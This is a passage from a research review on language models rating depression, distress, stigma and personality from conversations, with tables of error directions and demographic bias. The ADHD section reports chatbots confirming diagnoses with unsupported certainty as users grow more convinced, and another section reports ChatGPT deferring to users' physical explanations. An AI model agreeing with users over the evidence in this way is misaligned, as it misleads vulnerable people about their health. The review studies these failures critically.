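| Other clear errors | 22 / 14 | 33 / 11 | 31 / 12 |
| **All clear errors** | **73 / 78** | **145 / 68** | **141 / 96** |
| Ambiguous transcript | 69 / 28 | 66 / 22 | 84 / 34 |

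Without the ambiguous cases, GPT-4o's errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low, while Claude and Gemini still tended to overestimate. In the ambiguous cases, all three models usually gave higher scores than the psychiatrist. The psychiatrists had seen the patients' faces and heard their voices, so they may have had good reasons, missing from the transcript, for giving lower scores.

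The most common clear error was misapplying the severity criteria, which cover how often a symptom occurs, how long it lasts and how much it interferes with life. For example, a model might correctly note that a patient sleeps badly two nights a week but copes well at work, then score this as a 2 instead of a 1. Whether these errors ran too high or too low depended on the model. Given the same interviews and instructions, about 85% of Claude's and Gemini's errors of this kind were too high, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's.

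Confusing bodily illness with distress always led to overestimates. Cancer treatment can cause symptoms that closely resemble those of depression, and a model may count them as psychological. A model could also have dismissed real distress as a side effect of treatment, but the reviewer found no instance of this. Two rarer mistakes also led only to overestimates: treating a lasting personality trait as a current symptom, and counting a symptom from outside the one-to-two-week period under assessment. Although everyone in the sample had received cancer care, confusing bodily illness with distress caused only 30 of the 601 clear errors.

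Missed hints were the largest cause of underestimation for Claude and Gemini, and the second largest for GPT-4o. A patient who says her family manages fine without her may feel relieved or hopeless, and a model that takes the remark at face value will miss the hopelessness. Gemini therefore overrated many complaints by misapplying the criteria, but also overlooked serious distress that patients expressed indirectly. Raising its threshold would correct some of the overestimates, but it would not help Gemini catch hints and could cause more underestimates.

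The models' written reasons did little to prevent errors. Claude gave the best-structured reasons with the most supporting quotations, but GPT-4o agreed more closely with the psychiatrists. Errors also tended to be larger when the reasons went further beyond what the patient had said, although difficult cases may have caused both the larger errors and the less grounded reasons.

The sample limits how far these patterns generalise, since 88 of the 101 patients were women and 70 had breast cancer. A single psychiatrist assigned all the causes, though a second reviewed 150 of the errors and largely agreed with the first about which were ambiguous (kappa = 0.82).

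### When "not assessable" is an option

The models in the Korean study had to give a number even when the patient had said almost nothing relevant. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the ten models and 108 clinicians could rate each of 100 psychiatric items as present, absent or "not assessable". They assessed three simulated German interviews portraying depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians watched videos and the models read transcripts. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

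When the prompt included definitions of the items, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the average clinician and 49% for the weakest model. GPT-5.1 scored 81% on depression, 76% on mania and 60% on schizophrenia, while clinicians averaged 79%, 68% and 58%. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing the best of ten models after the test also inflates the top score.

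The next table compares GPT-5.1's errors with those in the clinicians' most common answer to each item. The average clinician made more errors than GPT-5.1, but the most common answers contain fewer, because individual mistakes partly cancel out in a group.

| Rating given | Reference rating | GPT-5.1 errors | Clinician errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | 9 | 14 |
| Present | Not assessable | 10 | 16 |
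| Absent | Present | 5 | 6 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 23 | 28 |
| Not assessable | Absent | 28 | 3 |
| Not assessable | Present | 9 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **84** | **69** |

The clinicians inferred 30 symptoms that the experts did not accept, compared with 19 for GPT-5.1, and the researchers conclude that clinicians tend to infer too many symptoms. The clinicians also marked 28 items as absent when the interview gave no basis for a judgement, so their broader problem was deciding on too little evidence. GPT-5.1 more often made the opposite mistake, answering "not assessable" on 37 items that the experts could rate.

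Part of this caution came from the missing video. Nine items, such as restlessness and blunted emotional expression, depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 declined to rate these in 17 of 27 cases, while the clinicians' most common answer was never "not assessable". It also declined to rate the other items more often than the clinicians did (19.4% against 11.4%), which suggests that it required stronger evidence in general.

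Software can turn a model's refusal into an error in either direction. For example, if a program stores "not assessable" as zero, the patient's total will be too low. Comparing these results with the Korean ones can't show how much the extra option mattered, because the models, languages and patients differed too. There were also only three interviews, all with the same trained actor playing the patient, so the results could easily change with other patients.

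### Sleep and weight loss on the Hamilton scale

*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, the small Hamilton scale test, also reports that GPT-4o tended to overrate bodily complaints. On three insomnia items and one item on general bodily symptoms, it tended to give a 3 where severity ranged from 0 to 2. The researchers ran each of the ten transcripts three times, using the version of GPT-4o available in November 2024.

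This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because the researchers counted only five such scores in 30 runs. Those four items also have a maximum of 2 on the standard Hamilton scale, so a 3 is impossible as well as high. Software could catch that mistake without any information about the patient. GPT-4o also added up the total wrongly in ten of the runs.

GPT-4o overrated some physical symptoms but missed weight loss in the same ten interviews. It scored all ten patients at 0 for weight loss, although the scripts called for different scores and the human experts got every one right.

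### Shrinkage towards the average

Even a system with no overall leaning can be wrong in a predictable direction for particular people. Suppose a system estimates PHQ-9 scores from conversations in a group whose average score is 8. Since a conversation never reveals everything, the system can reduce its typical error by keeping its estimates close to that average. In simplified form,

estimated score = average + factor × (true score − average).

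If the group's average is 8 and the shrinkage factor is 0.6, a person with a true score of 20 gets 8 + 0.6 × 12 = 15.2, and a person with a true score of 3 gets 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 5. This shrinkage towards the average makes high scores come out too low and low scores too high, while the group's average stays the same. For a model trained to minimise squared error, the factor is roughly the square of the correlation between estimated and true scores. Scores shrink more when a conversation reveals less.

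Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, found this pattern in real conversations. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available Chinese model, to predict PHQ-9 scores from people's first week of chatting with Ash, a mental health chatbot. All of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They tested the model on 422 users whose data it had not seen in training:

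| Questionnaire result | Users | Placed in too high a band | Placed in the right band | Placed in too low a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 23 | 31 | 0 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 32 | 46 | 14 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 24 | 54 | 42 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 0 | 51 | 76 |

The model overestimated nearly everyone with minimal symptoms and underestimated most people with severe ones, although the totals were fairly balanced, with 107 people placed too high and 132 too low. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because the model cannot place anyone below the lowest band or above the highest. But that limit alone does not explain why it correctly placed only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms. The correlation of 0.67 implies that estimates would be about 0.45 times as far from the average as true scores. The average in the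 full sample was 16, so someone with a true score of 3 would get about 10. The actual errors in the minimal band averaged 6.4 points, close to the 7 points this rough calculation predicts.

Some of the apparent overestimation may come from inaccurate questionnaire answers. Tieleman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check 750 other transcripts for passages that contradicted the person's questionnaire answers. It found contradictions in 10% of all transcripts but in 33% of those from people in the minimal band. Some of these people may have filled in the form carelessly and had more symptoms than their scores indicated.

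Whether shrinkage causes missed cases or false alarms depends on which side of the cut-off the group's average lies. In the invented group with an average of 8, a person with a true score of 11 gets 9.8 and misses the cut-off of 10. In a group with an average of 16 and the same shrinkage factor, a person with a true score of 7 gets 10.6 and is over the cut-off. Ash's users resemble the second group, and the model flagged 92% of those at or above 10 but also 36% of those below it. The model would probably overestimate the scores of many healthy people if a company used it unchanged on the general public, because it learned from a group in which high scores were normal.

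Shrinkage also makes changes look smaller than they are. With a factor of 0.6, a real worsening of ten points looks like six. Tieleman and colleagues caution against using their model for alerts about deterioration until they have tested it on changes within the same person. They note that its average error of about four points is close to the five-point change that clinicians usually consider meaningful.

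A model not trained on such scores has no group average to return to, and its errors can follow another pattern. In *Explaining GPT-4's Schema of Depression Using Machine Behavior Analysis*, Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024) asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to estimate PHQ-9 answers from short texts in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed. GPT-4 almost never gave the top score of 3. For fatigue, 34.6% of people gave themselves a 3, but GPT-4 gave a 3 to only 0.4%. The published distributions imply an average total of about 11.6 on the questionnaire and 6.6 from GPT-4. The two sets of totals still correlated at 0.71.

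This only half matches shrinkage, because GPT-4 scored severe symptoms too low but did not score absent symptoms too high to the same degree. For low mood, it gave a 0 about as often as people gave themselves one. Many symptoms did not appear in the texts. By GPT-4's count, only 11% of people mentioned sleep and 6% mentioned suicidal thoughts. Among people who mentioned suicidal thoughts, GPT-4's scores correlated with their questionnaire answers at 0.75, compared with 0.21 among those who did not. GPT-4 gave 88% of people a 0 on this item, while 60% gave themselves a 0 on the questionnaire, so it missed many people who had such thoughts but did not write about them.

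Longer texts may reduce the problem. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated the severity of depression from 77 psychiatrists' notes. Its weighted kappa with the average of three psychiatrists' ratings was 0.92 for longer notes and 0.72 for shorter ones. These figures measure agreement, not whether the ratings were too high or too low, but they are consistent with the idea that scores based on less evidence are less trustworthy.

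### When the user already suspects a diagnosis

In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's confidence alone can change a general chatbot's answer. They invented 24 adults who wondered whether they had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and wrote two five-turn versions of each person's story. In one version, the later turns added clinical facts, such as whether the difficulties began in childhood or whether poor sleep might explain them. In the other, the person reported a positive online screening test, identified with ADHD content online, grew more certain and finally asked the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in July and August 2026.

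Two trained raters judged whether each of the 1,440 replies expressed more certainty than the information justified. The table gives the share that did.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts added | 9.0% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| User's conviction increased | 9.7% | 13.9% | 20.1% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

Unsupported certainty had already tripled by the fourth turn, before the user asked for confirmation. Across all five turns, as the user grew more convinced, it occurred in 15.0% of ChatGPT's replies, 20.8% of Gemini's and 30.8% of Doubao's. When the added facts pointed to another explanation, the models' typical verdict moved from "ADHD possible" to "ADHD unlikely". But when the starting information was insufficient and only the user's conviction grew, the typical verdict rose from "insufficient evidence" to "ADHD likely".

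The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of conviction. A positive screening test is some evidence of ADHD, though weak. The researchers cite primary care data in which only about 12% to 22% of people who screened positive had it. The prompts in which conviction grew were also longer and mentioned ADHD about six times by the final turn, compared with about once in the other version, so repetition may account for part of the effect. Each turn took place in a new chat that contained the user's earlier messages but not the model's replies, so a real conversation could go better or worse, depending on what the chatbot had already said.

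Some of the results for the final turn are also hard to reconcile. The raters found unsupported confirmation of ADHD in 33.3% of those replies, but judged that the models kept to appropriate limits in about 83% of them. The rise over the five turns is large enough to take seriously, but the rate at which chatbots comply with a direct request remains uncertain.

Following the user's view can also lead to underestimation. *Sensing but not alerting* describes simulated conversations in which users asked ChatGPT about skin complaints and showed signs of a mental health problem. ChatGPT often recognised the signs but did not consistently recommend mental health care. The researchers suggest that it may have accepted the users' view that the problem was a skin condition. They used only a few scripted conversations, but the explanation is plausible. A chatbot that tends to agree with users will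 overestimate ADHD in someone who is convinced they have it, and will underestimate a psychiatric problem in someone who is convinced the cause is physical.

### Is there a general direction?

The errors run in both directions. GPT-4 underestimated depression in short written accounts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated distress in long interviews. Newer models also err both ways. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra often named a disorder where the psychologists in the Iranian study had named none, while GPT-5.1 was often too cautious to rate a symptom at all. Qin and colleagues' ConvScale scores for self-efficacy differed slightly from the questionnaire scores, in one direction on three items and in the other on seven.

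The balance can even reverse without any change in the model. Overestimations outnumber underestimations when

(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) > (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence.

With the error rates from the Korean study, GPT-4o would overestimate and underestimate equally often if 24% of items were clinically significant. The equivalent share is 29% for Gemini and 35% for Claude. The actual share was 19%, so all three overestimated more often than they underestimated. On a psychiatric ward where 40% of items were significant, the same error rates would lead all three to underestimate more often. The rates might well change on such a ward, but a finding that a model "overestimates" still applies only to a particular group and cut-off.

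The severity of a person's condition is often a better guide to whether a model will score them too high or too low than the model's overall record. Models are more likely to overestimate symptoms in people who have few, and to underestimate them in people with severe symptoms, especially those who don't mention their worst ones. A clinic that lowers a system's scores to reduce false alarms may therefore make the system less accurate for the patients who are most ill.

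## Which people are most likely to be misjudged?

A tool can be right equally often for two groups and still fail one of them badly. Suppose a chatbot screens two groups of 1,000 people, and 20% of each group have depression.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have depression | 200 | 200 |
| Found | 180 | 100 |
| Missed | 20 | 100 |
| Do not have depression | 800 | 800 |
| Falsely flagged | 130 | 50 |
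| Correct results | 850 | 850 |
| Share of cases missed | 10% | 50% |

The chatbot is 85% accurate in both groups. In group A most of its mistakes are false alarms, but in group B it misses half the people who need help. A developer who reported only accuracy would miss this difference, even with a separate figure for each group. Finding it requires comparing the groups' sensitivity and specificity.

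Some groups are more likely to be misjudged partly because people express distress differently. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that depressed men often become irritable or aggressive or turn to drugs and alcohol, so a system tuned to detect sadness would miss more men. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) cites evidence that frequent use of words such as "I" and "me", a common marker of depression, indicates it more reliably in some racial groups than in others. A flag is also less likely to be right in a group where the condition is rarer.

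A model may also treat a person's race, gender or age as evidence of a condition. This is sometimes reasonable, because some conditions are more common in some groups, but it is a mistake when the model gives these traits more weight than what the person has said.

### Sex, race and age in real interviews

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five models on interviews in which 555 people described recent stressful experiences. Each participant also had a SCID diagnostic interview. All five were more accurate about depression in men than in women, by 5 points for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 9 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 13 for DeepSeek and 17 for Llama 3.

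GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 91% of the men and 82% of the women, but a difference in how common depression was in the two groups could produce that gap on its own. Only 81 of the 555 people had major depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini, the best model, was right 86% of the time. If 9% of the men and 20% of the women had depression, the program would have been right for 91% of the men and 80% of the women.

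Junias and colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and found the opposite pattern. They gave GPT-4o-mini the DAIC-WOZ interviews, with one labelled example in the prompt. The model identified 81% of the women with depression and 74% of the men, and its balanced accuracy was 79% for women and 69% for men. But the sample had only 23 women and 19 men with depression, so the difference in sensitivity is only one or two people. With three or five examples in the prompt, sensitivity no longer differed significantly between men and women.

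The results on race are also mixed. In Zhu and colleagues' study, all five models were less accurate about depression in non-White participants, by 3 to 8 points. For anxiety, four models were 8 to 15 points less accurate, while GPT-4.1 Mini was equally accurate in both groups. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the gap was never more than 4 points, and three models had none. Three of the five models were slightly better at judging whether a person had any disorder when the participants were non-White.

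Zhu and colleagues had only about 120 non-White participants, and by a rough calculation, chance alone could explain a gap of up to about 8 points in one model's depression results. They also had to combine these participants into one group because the separate groups were so small. If a model overestimated distress in one of those groups and underestimated it in another, the combined figure could hide both errors.

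Junias and colleagues kept the groups separate, but their sample included only nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression. Mental-RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained on the interviews, had a sensitivity 71 percentage points lower for Hispanic than for White participants, but the Hispanic estimate depends on three people. Even if a system found all three, its true sensitivity could be as low as 29%. Researchers need roughly 100 people with the condition in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 75% in one from 90% in another. At a prevalence of 10%, that means about 1,000 participants per group.

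Neither study tested dialect separately from race. A model might misread an unfamiliar phrase even with no other information about the speaker, and a comparison by race can't isolate that kind of error.

Studies have found conflicting results for age. Zhu and colleagues found no consistent pattern, but only 40 of their participants were 65 or older, and about six of those would have had depression at the sample's overall rate. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) analysed transcribed speech in English, Spanish and Dutch and found that age significantly affected performance. They balanced the groups by discarding data, which left too little to examine ethnicity, education or income. In Sun and colleagues' hospital records, GPT-4.0 did best with the oldest patients.

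### The eating-disorder experiment

In real interviews, people's identities and words both vary, so it's hard to tell which a model is reacting to. McCalla and colleagues separated the two by writing 1,152 vignettes about patients with eating problems. Each one opened with the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, social class, command of English, and whether they lived in an urban area. The clinical description was meant to be identical for every kind of patient. Half the vignettes described clear anorexia nervosa, and half were ambiguous enough to suggest other diagnoses, such as depression.

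The researchers asked ten models, a cheaper and a more advanced one from each of five families, for the single most likely diagnosis. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the Claude models in February 2026 and the others in October 2025. They did not test GPT-5 or Gemini.

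In the clear cases, the patient's identity made practically no difference, because the models diagnosed anorexia nearly 100% of the time. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 23.6% of vignettes on average, and the answers varied widely with the opening lines:

| Patient described as | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
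| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| Higher social class | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Lower social class | 20.1% | 46.1% |

("Latine" is a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American origin. The depression figure for Asian patients is implied by the other figures.) Patients with limited English had 18% lower odds of an anorexia diagnosis and 22% higher odds of a depression diagnosis. Adults had 20% lower odds of an anorexia diagnosis than adolescents, but young adults did not differ significantly from adolescents. Living in an urban area made no significant difference to either diagnosis.

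McCalla and colleagues write that Latine patients were over nine times more likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, and Black patients over six times. Those figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in likelihood when a diagnosis is common. Latine patients received the diagnosis 2.9 times as often as White patients, and Black patients 2.5 times as often, based on the percentages in the table.

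The models' diagnoses also differed greatly between men and women, which the averages don't show. In 720 attempts, the models never diagnosed depression in White women, which implies that they diagnosed it in about half of the cases with White men. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients, so the overall excess for Black patients came entirely from women. The models diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 cases with Latine men, compared with 99 of 720 with Latine women.

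These results are so extreme that the vignettes themselves need checking. One published example of the ambiguous texts describes a patient who denies being preoccupied with weight, while phrases quoted elsewhere describe someone who keeps worrying about gaining it. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and the two versions may belong to different writing styles. But if some groups received one version more often, the difference in wording would account for part of the gap. The researchers have published all the vignettes, so others can check.

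An ambiguous case has no single right diagnosis, so even if the allocation was sound, the experiment shows how much a label changed the answer but not which group the models misjudged. Requiring one diagnosis probably enlarged the differences, since a model that slightly favours depression over anorexia must answer "depression" every time. McCalla and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which diagnoses stayed fairly stable across race, but treatment recommendations got worse when the prompt stated or implied the patient's race.

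### The same post in English and Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested whether the language of a text changes how a model rates it. They translated English social media posts into Chinese and asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, to rate the depression in each post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The instructions were in the same language as the post. Each model rated every post 30 times in each language, and Xu and Hu used the most frequent rating.

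| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy in Chinese | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Posts underestimated only in English | 11 | 17 |
| Posts underestimated only in Chinese | 43 | 46 |

Accuracy was similarly poor in English and Chinese, but the direction of the errors differed. Ratings were lower in Chinese, and they fell most for posts with moderate or severe depression, where a lower score is most dangerous. The shift also had a benefit, because both models tended to overestimate milder posts and did so less in Chinese. GPT-4o overestimated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese. The shift towards underestimation persisted when Xu and Hu used another translation method and when they removed the role the prompt had assigned to the model.

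Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have learned different social attitudes from texts in each language. Both models also gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese to most attitude questionnaires. GPT-4o detected 43% of stigmatising chatbot conversations in Chinese and 47% in English, while Qwen3-32B detected 44% and 55%. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because translation can also make a post sound milder.

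Translated posts are a poor substitute for what Chinese speakers would write. Xu and Hu cite research finding that Chinese patients more often describe depression through physical symptoms, which a translation of an English post would not reproduce. The gap for real Chinese speakers could therefore be larger or smaller than translated posts suggest.

### Simulated people and gender identity

The first version of *PsychBench* (Keough, 2026) reported that models' depression scores on the PHQ-8 were about 3 to 6 points too high for most groups and 5.4 points too low for transgender women. The study assessed only simulated people. In December 2025 and January 2026, it had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 answer questionnaires as 28,800 simulated people, using prompts that gave only each person's race, gender identity, income and relationship status.

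This measures what the models assume about a group, not how they would assess an individual transgender woman who described her own mood, sleep and worries.

The reported underestimation also depends on a doubtful benchmark. The models gave transgender women an average of 10.1, higher than the 7.4 they gave cisgender women (women who are not transgender). Keough counted 10.1 as too low against an expected average of 15.6. Yet the same version of the paper put the documented difference between transgender and cisgender people at 5 to 8 points, which would make the expected average for transgender women about 9 to 12. Another comparison in that version used the general population's average of 3.5 as the benchmark and found that the models overestimated low-income transgender women's scores by 9.8 points. A revised version, retitled *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, drops the claim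 of underestimation because no valid benchmark exists.

In the revised version, scores for other groups are still inflated by 2.8 to 5.5 points. Part of the excess may come from the setting, because people screened for depression tend to score higher than the general population. When Keough compared the simulated cisgender people with an estimated average for primary care patients, the excess fell from about 4 points to between 1.4 and 2.4. Some models also made the simulated people too alike. The standard deviation of DeepSeek-V3's scores was 1.65, compared with 3.94 in the population, so far fewer simulated people had very low or very high scores.

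The studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Junias and colleagues compared only men and women, so neither provides data on real transgender participants. Junias and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models more often recommended mental health assessments, urgent care or invasive procedures for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also cite a study that found no demographic bias in the tone or psychological language of a model that simulated conversations between doctors and patients.

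### Older adults and people with physical illness

Depression in later life is easy to miss because it may appear as tiredness, poor appetite, memory trouble or withdrawal from company. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that older people may also express suicide risk indirectly, for example by calling themselves a burden, refusing treatment or putting their affairs in order. A listener may mistake these signs for a normal reaction to ageing or bereavement.

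Xiao and colleagues asked three chatbots 90 written questions from imagined older adults and their carers. Thirty of the questions described emergencies. Two psychiatrists judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and a third settled important disagreements.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Seed2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all questions | 78.9% | 72.2% | 60.0% |
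| Acceptable answers, emergencies | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Emergencies treated as less urgent than they were | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.5 Instant, the best of the three chatbots, understated the urgency of five out of 30 emergencies. The study shows that the chatbots can miss urgent cases even when the question states the person's age or circumstances. It can't show that they serve older people worse, because it has no matching questions about younger adults.

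Physical illness can mislead a model in either direction. Kim and colleagues found that some of cancer patients' bodily symptoms were counted as distress, but their study had no physically healthy comparison group. Xiao and colleagues warn of a more dangerous confusion, where a sudden change in mood or behaviour looks like depression but comes from delirium, an infection or a reaction to medication.

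### People who hold back

A conversational assessment depends on what people are willing to say, and they may say less to a chatbot because they feel more judged by it. In four experiments and a qualitative study, Raimi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Judgmental Bot* that participants considered a mental health screening chatbot more judgemental than a human professional, although the interactions were identical. Participants were then less willing to use the service, disclose information or follow its recommendations. They said the chatbot rushed to judgement without fully understanding the problem, and they felt less heard. These findings contradict the assumption, often made by developers, that people will be more open with a machine because it can't look down on them.

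*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. In it, 22 adults talked with two identical chatbots, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. But their answers to the other chatbot were more emotional, and they did not trust either one significantly more. They discussed everyday topics such as work and social life, so people might behave differently when asked about suicidal thoughts.

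If people tell a chatbot less, it will probably underestimate their distress, but neither experiment measured that. Researchers would need to compare what the same people tell a chatbot and a clinician, then check whether the missing information changes the score. Such a study could also show whether some groups hold back more than others.

People who hide nothing can still be missed because they seem to be coping. Zhu and colleagues counted keywords in the short reasons that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. When the model missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, it had often noted clear symptoms but also written that the person was functioning well, was coping or had support. It was more likely to report a disorder when it mentioned problems at work or in daily life. These written reasons may not reveal what produced the answers. The interviews also included questions about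 coping and support but none directly about symptoms, so people with a disorder had more opportunity to sound well than in a standard screening.

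## Can a conversation measure stigma or a stigmatised trait?

Researchers have tried to detect both prejudice and stigmatised traits from conversations, but the two tasks go wrong in different ways. Detecting prejudice requires a system to classify the attitude a remark expresses, as when a landlord tells a chatbot that he would never let a flat to someone with schizophrenia. A tenant who mentions hearing voices reveals a trait that the landlord may hold against her. To infer traits such as autism, addiction, a personality disorder or sexual orientation, a system has to work out what a remark indicates about a speaker who may never have mentioned the subject.

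### Seven questions about Avery

Meng, Chen and colleagues (*What is Stigma Attributed to?*, 2025) built a public collection of interviews for testing whether models can recognise prejudice against people with mental illness. A chatbot talked with each of 684 participants for about 20 minutes. After some small talk, it told them a story about Avery, a fictional person whose depression affects work and friendships. It then asked seven questions in random order, adapted from an established stigma questionnaire, and followed up when an answer was short.

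Two research assistants, guided by a mental health specialist, separately read the 4,141 usable exchanges. They labelled each one as free of stigma (53.9%) or as showing one of seven kinds:

| Kind of stigma | What the chatbot asked | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Is Avery's situation mainly the result of Avery's own actions? | 9.5% |
| Social distance | Would you accept Avery as a tenant? | 9.2% |
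| Fear | Would you feel frightened or threatened when travelling with Avery? | 8.9% |
| Anger | Would you be angry if Avery yelled at someone at a party? | 7.2% |
| Coercive segregation | Should Avery leave the neighbourhood and go into hospital? | 6.5% |
| Helping | Would you help Avery with work projects? | 3.8% |
| Pity | Would you feel concern and sympathy? | 1.0% |

With only a basic instruction, GPT-4o chose the right label 57.8% of the time, hardly better than a program that always answers "no stigma". When the prompt included the annotators' full codebook, with definitions, keywords and rules, GPT-4o was right 83.5% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 84.7%. A vague request to check someone for prejudice is therefore likely to give poor results, even from a model that does much better with detailed instructions.

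Meng and colleagues examined the 137 exchanges that GPT-4o still got wrong and found many polite, well-meant remarks. Some participants attributed their doubts to other people, saying for example that neighbours might find Avery hard to understand. Others wrote that Avery "definitely" needed something, offered to teach Avery how to live, played down the illness, or described being so careful around Avery that they treated Avery as an inferior. One participant was willing to rent a home to Avery but would have to think more about sharing one. A filter for offensive language would miss most of this, because the stigmatising answers scored lower for toxicity than texts in existing collections of veiled hate speech and microaggressions.

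Some of these "errors" are debatable. A person who predicts that neighbours will avoid Avery may be disguising a personal view or may be right about the neighbours. Stigma questionnaires distinguish the two, and Xu and Hu used separate scales for the prejudice people perceive in society and the prejudice they hold themselves. In another exchange, a participant called Avery's situation "partially" Avery's own doing, then insisted that mental illness is never a personal weakness. The annotators labelled this as stigma, but another reader might not. The two annotators agreed on 87% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.71. GPT-4o's kappa with their final labels was 0.76, so it matched those labels about as well as the annotators had matched each other. A model that scores higher may only have learned these two people's judgements.

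The labels also apply to single exchanges, and judging a whole person is harder. If GPT-4o's 16.5% error rate applied independently to seven answers, only about 28% of people would have all seven labelled correctly. Nobody has established how many stigmatising answers make a person prejudiced. Nearly half of all exchanges received a stigma label, so if one label were enough, most participants would be classified as prejudiced.

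Models can also label neutral text as prejudiced. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) summarises a test in which models classified clinical notes as stigmatising or not. Accuracy ranged from 56% for care plans to 69% for emergency notes. The models made the most errors on long, dense notes, where they mistook plain descriptions of complex illness for judgemental language.

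### Personality from an interview

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). These traits are less sensitive than a diagnosis, but an employer or a dating service may still hold a low score against someone. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences for *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*. They compared the scores given by four models, including GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, with 518 participants' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire.

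The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. All the models gave too many moderate and high scores, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Yet GPT-4.1 Mini's trait scores were almost the same across three runs on the same interviews, so a user who repeated the assessment to check it would wrongly conclude that it was reliable enough to trust.

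One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while the person's own answers gave 2.0. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that the model treated an unusual week as evidence of a lasting trait. Correlations were close to zero with the first 100 words of an interview and rose to about 0.2 for some traits with the first 1,000, but using the full interview did not improve them further.

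Two features of the study may have made the models look worse than they are. The questionnaire has only two items per trait, so the reference scores are noisy too. The researchers also removed common English words from the transcripts with a standard software package whose usual list of such words includes "not", so "I'm not outgoing" could have reached the model as "outgoing".

Asking about the traits deliberately seems to work better. In the 33-person study by Matšenas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash held conversations designed to bring out each trait. Its scores correlated with a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.42 for conscientiousness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.46 for openness and 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true correlation could be from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion. The participants were mostly young, educated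 and used to technology. Matšenas and colleagues also cite a system trained on more than three million job interviews, which had an average correlation of 0.37.

### What a moderate correlation means for one person

Matšenas and colleagues conclude that conversational assessment could complement or partly replace questionnaires in hiring, dating and education. Those uses require a judgement about an individual, and a moderate correlation is a weak basis for one. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the typical error that remains after using an AI score is

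remaining error = √(1 − *r*²) × error from assuming that everyone is average,

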